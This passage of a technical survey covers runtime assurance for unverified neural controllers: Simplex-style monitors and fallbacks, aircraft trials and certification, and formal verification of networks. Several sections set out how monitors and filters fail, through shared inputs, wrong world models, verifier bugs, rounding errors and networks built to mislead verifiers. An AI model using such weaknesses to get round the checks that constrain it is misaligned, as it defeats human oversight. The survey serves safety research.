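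A network trained behind a filter may not learn to avoid unrecoverable actions. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance an inverted pendulum in two ways. In the first, a filter replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action, and the network learned from the replacement. In the second, the network received a penalty for its own bad action, and the run ended safely. With the filter removed, networks trained the first way proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained the second way never did. The result held for two learning algorithms and when the filter substituted random recoverable actions. Phan and colleagues invented the second method and compared the two on only one simple task, but the result has a plausible explanation. Training that never exposes a network to the consequences of its bad proposals gives it no incentive to stop making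 them. The envelope's guarantee still holds for such a network, but the fallback will have to intervene often, and a good safety record behind the filter is no evidence that the network would be safe without it.

### Checking the fallback at run time

The hardest part of a Simplex design is often the fallback. For the braking vehicle, R follows from one formula. For systems with nonlinear dynamics, there is no direct method for constructing a verified fallback and its decision module, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. Their design leaves the fallback unverified as well and checks each of its plans before relying on it:

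1. The main controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback extends it to a whole sequence, which begins with that command and ends in a condition that is safe for good. A car might steer to the side of the road and stop.
3. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the system stays safe throughout, the module stores this sequence in place of the old one. Otherwise it keeps the old one.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored sequence.

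The proof is again an induction, but on plans instead of states. The module starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, and the rest of a safe plan is still safe after the first command is executed. The fallback can therefore propose a nonsensical plan, or none, without endangering the system. If a check takes too long, the module continues with the stored plan, so slow computation reduces performance but not safety.

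Engineers must instead trust the first plan, the model that the decision module simulates, and the module itself, which does much more work than before. They also want the module to accept good plans. Mehmood and colleagues point out that a module that rejected everything would be perfectly safe, so they prove in a second theorem that the main controller always stays in control if it proposes only recoverable commands, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

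They tested the design in two simulations. In one, robots standing in a circle all drove to the opposite side. With 12 robots, the module rejected a proposal ten times and used the stored plan instead. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units (the required minimum was 1.7). In a variant with seven robots, the team added uncertainty about the robots' positions and movements. The module then had to compute sets of possible futures, which took about two milliseconds on a laptop.

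The other simulation had F-16 aircraft flying toward each other across a circle. The fallback was a set of neural networks based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. Designers had developed that system for two aircraft, and with three, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, let them come no closer than 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come within 1,600 feet and so interfered less with their routes. With fifteen aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision. Black-Box Simplex kept all fifteen at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and without being programmed to, they flew in a roundabout-like pattern.

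This is an impressive result for two untrustworthy controllers, but the half-foot margin shows how much the guarantee depends on the model. The decision module predicted the aircraft's movements with the same equations that the simulation used to move them, so its predictions were almost perfect. Real aircraft fly in wind, and to allow for that the module would have to compute sets of possible futures, as it did for the robots. The robots' equations are linear, however, and Mehmood and colleagues call this computation currently intractable for large nonlinear systems like the fifteen aircraft, with their 240 state variables.

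Speed is also a problem. The team's code simulates one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. One processor simulating fifteen in turn would run at less than four times real time, so in the two seconds between decisions it could simulate only about the next seven seconds of flight, and crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes.

### Proposals for foundation models and groups of agents

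Several proposals from 2026 use foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as the unverified controller. Zheng and colleagues would use a whole chain of perception, reasoning and planning in that role. They describe this as separating capability from authority. The learned system can propose anything, but it controls the vehicle only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold.

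The weak point is the monitor's input. The braking vehicle's decision module takes its input from a radar, whereas the inputs to the monitor that Zheng and colleagues propose include a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects in a scene and how they relate. Neural networks help to build this model from sensor data. If they fail to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian may be missing from the monitor's input too, and safety again depends on the learned component, as in the emergency-braking system of the first section. To address this, Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" when their confidence is low, but this does not help when a network is wrong with high confidence. They also warn that thresholds set by testing are not formal guarantees.

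*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) extends the pattern to a hierarchy of agents. Learned agents propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential proposal against hard limits, and validated physics software or a collision-avoidance algorithm makes the final decision. Much of the evidence concerns usefulness, such as a rise from under 1% to 74% in the share of airflow simulations that ran to a stable solution on unfamiliar aircraft shapes. Simulation is also an easy case for a gate, because a refused step leaves the simulation unfinished and hurts nobody. The same company wants to use the system for nuclear reactors, where doing nothing is not always safe and several of the mechanisms are still research targets.

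Systems further from physical control keep less of the original guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud-computing infrastructure. The gate enforces the procedure for admitting a change, but the judgement that the change is not a mistake remains probabilistic. *ADMITBench* (2026) is a benchmark for advice that language models give to industrial operators. An independent evaluator judges each proposal, but the paper disclaims the formal guarantees of a verified Simplex system.

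*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting such safety concepts to language-model agents an open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning and protocol breaches instead of hardware faults or explicit logic errors. This is probably not the main obstacle, since the Simplex proof holds whatever causes a bad proposal. A bigger problem is that such an agent usually has no known recoverable set and no fallback that provably stays inside one.

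## Aircraft tests of unverified networks under runtime assurance

Unlike language-model agents, aircraft usually have a fallback. A taxiing aircraft can stop, and a flying one can level its wings and climb. DARPA and the US Air Force have tested runtime assurance on several aircraft, sometimes with a neural network in control and sometimes with a human pilot. A few of the safeguards were backed by a proof, and others only by flight tests or a pilot in the cockpit.

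### The taxiing aircraft

In the Boeing taxiing system that the Collins team used for DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, a neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline of the runway or taxiway, called the cross-track error. A controller steers using this estimate. TaxiNet, a network for this task, has 24 layers, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) counts a taxi run as a failure if the cross-track error reaches 2 metres on either side. Avoiding obstacles on the runway is a separate property.

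*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why the Collins team, which Cofer led, relied on an envelope rather than on verifying the network. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers normally provide this by tracing the code to requirements and measuring how much of it their tests have exercised. Neither method works for a network, because its weights do not correspond to requirements and a few tests can exercise all of its code without showing how it behaves on other images.

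Three monitors estimate the cross-track error without using the network:

- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's velocity over time. The system prefers this estimate when it is available.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over when GPS is unavailable or has the larger error.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best earlier estimate. The system uses it only when it has neither of the others.

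The inertial monitor comes last because a constant acceleration error makes a position estimate drift faster over time than a constant velocity error does. A velocity error of 0.1 m/s puts the estimate off by 2 metres after 20 seconds and 6 metres after a minute. An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² also puts it off by 2 metres after 20 seconds, but by 18 metres after a minute. The system limits the GPS monitor's drift by resetting it from the vision monitor's estimate. This means the two monitors are not fully independent, because the vision monitor's mistakes about the line can carry over to the GPS monitor.

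A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The manager bases its command on both the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest, much as the braking vehicle's decision module does. Slowing down is often enough, because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and the system uses the result to decide when the aircraft may recover from an intervention.

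The team proved some of this. It modelled the architecture in AADL, a language for describing embedded systems, and gave each component a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. The AGREE tool checks whether these contracts together imply the contract of the whole system. The team also wrote formal specifications for the selector and the contingency manager, and generated both programs from them with proofs of correctness. It used another tool, Resolute, to organise the evidence into a structured safety argument.

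However, the real aircraft will stay on the runway only if the position estimates are as accurate as the monitors assume and the stored data on braking, the runway and the camera's calibration are correct. Proofs about the selector and the contingency manager cannot establish either condition.

The team deliberately trained defective networks for the demonstration. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. The monitors' successful interventions are good evidence that they can catch networks that fail in unfamiliar light, because the monitors do not use the network's output, but weak evidence that they can catch faults that also affect the monitors. If the vision monitor shares the network's camera, for example, dirt on the lens could cause errors in both while GPS is unavailable.

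He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, used a flight simulator to study a similar taxiing system with its camera partly blocked by dirt or an insect. They also measured how well the system tracked the centreline from different starting positions and headings. Almost no runs succeeded when the aircraft was allowed to stray 30 feet from the centreline, about half succeeded at 40 feet, and all succeeded at 50 feet. The wide range of starting conditions partly explains these poor results, but they still suggest that a monitor may have to do a lot. The researchers set the monitor's alarm limits using statistical models fitted to such simulations, so an error in those models could make the envelope wrong.

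Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because satellite navigation and line detection do the same job without a learned component. But there may be no simpler method to check the network against when it has to recognise an unfamiliar obstacle in a picture.

### Avoiding other aircraft

The programme's second problem was keeping an aircraft clear of others in flight. Boeing trained a fairly small network, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, to plan a detour around another aircraft and back to the original route. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how the network was trained by reinforcement learning over about three years of simulated time. The simulated aircraft was limited to turning at 3 degrees per second, below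 the real aircraft's 5, so that the real one could fly any route the network planned.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was inevitable. An envelope could not have prevented these failures either, because the aircraft started outside the recoverable set. Osipychev and colleagues still consider the failure rate too high for the network to fly without an assurance monitor. Boeing demonstrated the system on a full-size Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021.

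Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes the runtime assurance software around the network. The network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The software predicts where both routes would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft will go, then selects a plan based on whether it keeps the two aircraft well apart. The team's demonstrations included a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network. The predictions rely on the other aircraft's broadcast position and on assumptions about how it will fly, so a sudden turn could invalidate them.

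Cofer and two co-authors also examined the network itself, using Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. They found that the network always turns away from an aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but fails to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which nobody had intended. This failure is a strong argument for keeping the envelope and for analysing the network instead of relying on its 98% average.

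### The F-16's ground-collision system

Runtime assurance has its best operating record with human pilots. In the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter, the pilot is in effect the unverified controller. Pilots can lose consciousness or become disoriented during hard manoeuvres, and flying into the ground has been the leading cause of F-16 deaths. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the system uses GPS and a digital terrain map, and starts a recovery "at the last instant". It rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

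Starting the recovery late makes the system less conservative. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and an envelope that kept interrupting them would hinder them. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that an older system could only warn the pilot, and that its warnings usually came late and some were false. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers have adjusted Auto GCAS since 2010 to protect pilots in more situations with fewer nuisance activations. A larger altitude margin gives more protection but also causes more interruptions, so the engineers also changed how the system predicts the aircraft's path and how it recovers.

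Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter fleet, reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights with no failures. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, they would rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 560 with 95% confidence. That is far from the reliability that civil aviation requires of critical systems, but a recovery system that usually works still helps a pilot who is about to hit the ground.

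By 2016 the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s and confirmed four cases in which it saved a pilot. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) reports that the fourth pilot had passed out. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, later counted ten pilots and nine aircraft saved, as quoted by Defence Blog. This evidence comes from testing and use rather than formal proof, and it is more persuasive than many proofs would be.

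Pilots can override Auto GCAS, which makes sense because a pilot may see that the terrain map is wrong. A neural network with the same override could bypass the envelope meant to constrain it, so engineers would have to remove the override or give it to someone else before putting a network in the pilot's place.

### Guardrails and AI agents on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test autonomous flight. In May 2024 an AI system flew it at more than 550 miles an hour with the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, on board (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*).

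That September the aircraft flew with an envelope that did have a safety theorem, but with a human pilot as the main controller. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call the envelope Guardrails. Its fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees. The software repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates h, the smallest safety margin along the way. If h is zero or more, the aircraft is in the recoverable set. Guardrails then blends the two controllers instead of switching between them:

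command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the fallback gains influence. When βh is 3, the fallback contributes 5% of the command, and when βh is 1, it contributes 37%. At h = 0 it has complete control. A theorem shows that a modelled aircraft under this rule never leaves the recoverable set. The only condition on the main controller is that its commands must not jump abruptly as the aircraft's state changes, and ordinary neural networks satisfy it.

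The modelled aircraft is much simpler than an F-16. It is a single point that flies exactly where its nose points, in still air, and responds to commands with a simple delay. To test whether the guarantee carried over to the real aircraft, the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. These included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a geofence, and a load on the pilot of between 0.2 and 4 times normal gravity (g). Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, and Guardrails held the altitude limits and the geofence.

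The load on the pilot exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software only capped the command, because in the model the load cannot exceed its limits as long as the command stays within them. The real aircraft responds in a more complicated way and overshot. A small extra margin would solve the problem. The guardrails also seemed conservative. They began to intervene quite far above the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit.

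Learned agents have since flown the aircraft much more. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in April 2026 they intercepted airborne targets 27 times over eight flights, using live data from an infrared sensor. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, in a parallel programme, the school put another company's agent on board and tested safety protocols meant to keep autonomous systems within limits set by the operator. The article reports no proof that the protocols do this.

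The Air Force's VENOM programme uses ordinary F-16s with added hardware and software. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an AI agent began to control one in flight about a month after the first test flights in June, while a pilot in the cockpit monitored it. A pilot can react to dangers that nobody thought to specify, but this safeguard offers no guarantee and will not be available on uncrewed aircraft.

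### What certification authorities ask for

Runtime assurance would be much more useful if regulators accepted it as a substitute for verifying the network. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, sets out how to bound the behaviour of an unmanned aircraft that contains a function too complex for ordinary verification. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explain the reasoning behind the standard's revision. ASTM (2021) gives both ground-collision avoidance and a machine-learning autopilot as examples. Cofer described the aim as persuading the FAA that developers could keep changing the complex function after the first certification without recertifying the vehicle. If the FAA agreed, it would be accepting that the safety guarantee does not depend on that function.

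The US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, implicitly assume that engineers can verify a controller directly. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to satisfy these criteria with a neural controller behind a filter, which changes unsafe commands only as much as needed to make them safe. In the usual argument, engineers verify the controller and the vehicle and conclude that the aircraft is safe. With a filter, they must also verify the filter, but they need to verify only simpler properties of the controller and the vehicle.

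Rowanhill and colleagues analysed two sections of the handbook and found two criteria there that a complex network could not practically meet by direct verification. One concerns software's contribution to hazards. The filter only partly satisfies this criterion, because it prevents only the hazards that its constraints describe. A geofence, for instance, does not prevent an aircraft from running out of fuel. The other criterion requires a plan for verifying every function of the system, and the filter's safety argument can supply the part of that plan that direct verification of the network cannot.

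The filter's mathematics rests on published proofs, but someone must also show that the safety constraints are right and that the models of the aircraft and its surroundings are good enough. As evidence, Rowanhill and colleagues ask for peer review, sign-off by the responsible authority, more realistic simulations and documented limits on disturbances. Much of the argument therefore depends on expert judgement about the safety specification and the world model, even though its core is a theorem. Rowanhill and colleagues developed the argument for an abstract architecture, so an applicant would still have to gather the evidence for a particular aircraft.

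Writing the specification gets harder as the learned component takes on larger decisions. Barron Associates, working for the Air Force Research Laboratory in 2014, planned monitors and fallbacks for several levels of an unmanned aircraft's control software. Their contracts covered stable attitude at a low level and safe spatial separation at a higher one, but for mission planning, the top level, they had entered "TBD" for both the assumptions and the guarantees. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022), a study with authors from the laboratory, used a systematic hazard analysis to find the constraints that a neural autopilot's envelope should enforce.

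European and American guidance now favours runtime assurance, but it had not become a certification regime by November 2026. Grosvenor and colleagues find that in papers from the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, learned components sit behind independent monitors and a human keeps a supervisory role. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that builds such systems, which gives them a reason to emphasise the agreement. They acknowledge, however, that the documents range from concept papers to an unfinished joint standard from the industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE.

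The draft SAE and EUROCAE process, as Cofer outlined it in 2023, also requires more than an envelope. Developers must show that their training data represent the conditions in which the aircraft will operate, and must test how the trained network handles new inputs, small disturbances and conditions near the edge of its intended use. Cofer thought that simple networks with a few numerical inputs could meet such requirements even in the most critical roles, but that image-processing networks could not yet do so. A camera network like the taxiing aircraft's would therefore have trouble gaining approval for a critical role, even with a good envelope.

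### How much of each envelope is proved

None of these cases exactly fits the description "envelope proved, network unproved", which people often use to sum up the defence approach. The taxiing aircraft comes closest, but the proofs cover only parts of its envelope. The collision-avoidance work is nearly the reverse, because the proof Cofer reports is about the network. The table also includes the HACMS helicopter for comparison.

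| Programme | Proved item | Property | Status of the learned component | Does "envelope proved, network unproved" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS helicopter | Kernel and geofence software | Isolation; correct geofence code | None on board | Only the first half |
| Assured Autonomy, taxiing | Monitor selector and contingency manager | Both programs meet their specifications | Unverified; badly trained on purpose in tests | Mostly, but the monitors' accuracy is an assumption |
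| Assured Autonomy, collision avoidance | The network | It turns away from a nearby aircraft flying in the same direction | One property proved, one fault found | No; the reported evidence for the envelope is from demonstrations |
| F-16 Auto GCAS | None reported | Recovery before hitting the ground, shown by tests and use | None; a human pilot flies | No |
| Guardrails on the X-62A | Blending rule | A simplified aircraft stays in the recoverable set | None in these tests; a human pilot flew | Only the first half, and only for the model |
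| AI agents on the X-62A, 2026 | None reported | Operator-set limits, tested on the aircraft | Unverified | Only the second half |
| VENOM F-16s | None reported | None; a pilot monitors the agent | Unverified | Only the second half |
| Neural control under MIL-HDBK-516C | Mathematics of the filter | A modelled vehicle keeps to its safety constraints | Unverified and hypothetical | Yes, on paper |

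## Proving properties of the neural network itself

The fault that Cofer and two co-authors found in the collision-avoidance network shows the main attraction of analysing a network directly. A proof covers inputs that no tester would think of, and if the property is false, the verification program can often find an input that violates it. Engineers can then fix the network before anyone flies with it.

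### Verifying two units by hand

Most verification methods began with networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of the numbers from the previous layer and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active if z is positive and inactive if it outputs 0. For any fixed set of active units, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. Verification is difficult because different inputs activate different units.

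Suppose a tiny network sets the braking vehicle's speed, as a fraction of its maximum, from a rescaled distance x between −1 and 2:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

speed = h₁ − h₂

The property to prove is that the speed never exceeds 1. Case splitting goes through every combination of active and inactive units:

| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | x from −1 to 0 | 0 |
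| Active | Inactive | x from 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | x from 1 to 2 | x − (x − 1) = 1 |
| Inactive | Active | None, since x cannot be below 0 and above 1 | None |

The property holds in every case. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

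Bound propagation calculates limits layer by layer instead of checking each case. The simplest version uses intervals. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the speed lies between −1 and 2. These limits are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the upper limit combines h₁ = 2, which requires x = 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 1.

Such errors grow quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, used intervals for some inner layers of digit-recognition networks and compared the results with those of a tighter method. One bound was off by about 6 in a four-layer network and by about 790 in a six-layer one.

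The tighter method, CROWN, bounds each unit with straight lines, which preserve the connection to x. Between −1 and 2, h₁ is never above the line ⅔(x + 1), and h₂ is never below a(x − 1) for any slope a from 0 to 1. Therefore:

speed ≤ ⅔(x + 1) − a(x − 1)

With a = 0, the limit is 2 again. With a = ⅔, x cancels out and the limit is 4/3, the lowest any slope achieves but still more than 1. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

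Branch and bound now splits the problem, but only where the bounds are too loose. Splitting on the first unit gives two branches:

- If x is at most 0, h₁ is 0. The second unit must be inactive too, so the speed is 0.
- If x is above 0, h₁ is exactly x. The bound becomes x − a(x − 1), which is 1 when a = 1.

Both branches satisfy the property, so one split completes the proof. If the speed limit were 0.9, the search would find a counterexample such as x = 0.95. On a large network, the program may run out of time before it resolves every branch, in which case it returns "unknown".

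### ACAS Xu and the first useful proofs

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints that is unrelated to the Simplex architecture. It searches for an input that violates the property, temporarily allowing some units to break the ReLU rule and repairing them one by one. If a unit has been repaired five times, Reluplex splits on it, which means checking its active and inactive cases separately. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

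They tested it on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The designers had first stored the system's advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. Its output is a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

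Reluplex checked ten properties. Two of them state that a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it tested, and each proof took about 11 minutes or less per network. Another property took 50 hours on a single network, and some runs never finished.

One property was false for 35 networks. It states that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant, and Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. A counterexample shows only that the network violates the property, and people have to decide whether the network or the property is wrong.

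Verifiers have since become much faster. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) still uses these networks, with 186 combinations of network and property and a limit of about two minutes for each. Three programs settled all 186, proving 139 and refuting 47 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). The winner took about two seconds for many of them.

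### Correct advice and a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) asked whether an aircraft that follows this advice avoids collisions. This requires a closed-loop analysis, which includes the aircraft's movement and the new advice it receives every second. They made the task easier for the networks by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They counted an encounter as unsafe if the two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

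The program starts from the unsafe states and works backwards, one second at a time. At each step it finds which earlier states and advice could have led there. If it reaches a state where the aircraft are still outside the system's range of 60,760 feet, it has found a complete path to a near-collision. It rounds the state to a grid and runs the network at each grid point to keep the number of possibilities finite.

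The program usually found an unsafe path in less than a minute, and the original, unrounded networks also failed on these paths. In one case, a fast intruder is overtaking a slow aircraft that is already moving out of its way, and the network's advice turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, as the intruder's relative angle passes from −180 to 180 degrees. This is a tiny physical change but the largest possible jump in that input.

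These results are consistent with what Reluplex proved. Each of its properties concerns one piece of advice in one kind of situation. "Turn if the intruder is directly ahead" does not require the turn to be in a useful direction or prevent later advice from undoing it, and it does not apply to an intruder coming from behind. To prove the whole system safe, someone must also use a world model to prove that these local properties together ensure safety. The induction in the Simplex proof does this for an envelope.

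Bak and Tran also show how much a proof about networks can establish when it includes the aircraft's movement. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they proved in 32 minutes that the system with rounded inputs is safe against every intruder covered by their assumptions. Simulation could not have established this, and it is also poor at finding rare failures. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, 150 million random simulations produced only about seven unsafe encounters, all with an aircraft slower than 350 feet per second, while the backward search found one with an aircraft flying at 964 feet per second.

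This proof needs no fallback or monitor in flight. However, unlike an envelope proof, it holds only for these 45 networks, and engineers have to repeat it if anyone retrains them. It also covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so engineers would have to deploy that version. Bak and Tran think certifiers might like this version because it behaves like a large lookup table.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

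*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven programs. Thirteen competed in VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN won both competitions, and in 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

The table shows some of the winner's results as Ladner and colleagues report them. "Settled" includes both proofs and counterexamples.

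| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice is right in a given region | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000 to 680,000 | Plans break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to between one and all pixels | 18 of 18 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label survives a shift of one brightness step in 255 | 123 of 200 |
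| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Label survives shifts of 1 to 15 brightness steps | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

Other verification problems involve checking whether a larger input always gives a larger output, or whether a network is a valid safety certificate for a control system.

The table also shows that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A small change to an image may leave most of a large network's units in the same state, so the verifier has few units to split into cases. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, multiply internal quantities together, which is harder to bound than a ReLU. The two transformers in the competition have only two or three layers and are tiny by current standards, yet the winner could not settle more than a third of their problems.

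One program reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that it is better, because the benchmark's creators had removed most of the cases with a known counterexample, and a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well.

### Bugs and rounding in the verifier

A verifier is part of the trusted computing base, and verifiers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so once, and another program did so 955 times because of a last-minute bug. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users need not trust the verifier. Vibecheck, which came second, gave no incorrect results. Bak and Wehbe built it in two months by having the AI tool Claude Code write it.

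Rounding is harder to deal with. The two-unit proof used exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0 if the computer adds the 1 before subtracting, and 1 if it adds it afterwards. A network adds up thousands of numbers, and the order may differ between processors.

Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but acknowledged that they could not guarantee soundness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presented efficient ways to find inputs on which two verifiers were wrong. Szász and colleagues point out that even a verifier that handles its own rounding correctly may bound only the result of exact arithmetic. They argue that bounding what the deployed machine will compute is much harder computationally.

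They designed their networks to mislead verifiers. For an honestly trained network, rounding probably matters only when an output is very close to its limit, and requiring a small margin should help. That is less reassuring if a supplier might have tampered with the network.

In 2026, VNN-COMP tightened its rules so that a counterexample can overturn another program's proof only if it violates the property exactly, on one fixed version of the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not make them valid on other machines. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for another family of methods.

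### No formula for a runway

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "the intruder is near and approaching from the left" as inequalities. A camera network's inputs are pixels, but Zheng and colleagues note that safety requirements are about objects and how they move relative to each other, and nobody has a formula for which pixel values show a runway.

Researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for images close to a known one. The regions these proofs cover are tiny. In one set of 100 competition problems, a robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The winner settled 99 of them, but a camera on a taxiing aircraft moves much further between frames. A runway in fog may also look nothing like any of the known images, and then the proofs would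 not cover it.

Text has the same difficulty. In another set of problems, small networks classify sentences that a language model has converted into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier checks a box around several rewordings of a sentence. Even if the proof succeeds, someone still has to assume that other rewordings fall inside the box.

One way around this is to verify the network together with a learned image generator:

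1. Engineers train a second network to draw the camera image for a given physical state. It also takes a few extra numbers that represent variations in the surroundings.
2. They feed its images into the network they want to check. The two now form one network, whose inputs are the physical state and the extra numbers.
3. They verify the combined network over a range of states, just as they would verify ACAS Xu.

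Ladner and colleagues include a case much like the taxiing aircraft of the previous section. The combined network takes four meaningful inputs in place of thousands of pixels: the distance from the centreline, the heading error and two numbers for the surroundings. A counterexample is therefore a specific position on the taxiway, with a picture that an engineer can look at. Nine of the thirteen programs settled all 60 problems in this case.

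The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. To apply it to the real aircraft, engineers must assume that the generator can produce every image the camera might deliver, and that each image matches the stated position. Two numbers are unlikely to represent rain, a repainted line, a parked truck and an insect on the lens. The generator is part of the world model, and nobody has shown that it is a sound overapproximation. Engineers can compare its images with real ones, but that is testing, with the same weakness as testing the original network.

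Another benchmark depends even more on learned parts. A generator draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier checks that the two distances roughly agree. The two networks were trained together. Even if the verifier proves that they agree about the distance, both may be wrong about a real vehicle. The winner proved agreement in 8 of the 21 problems and found disagreements in 12.

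### Large models and possible answers

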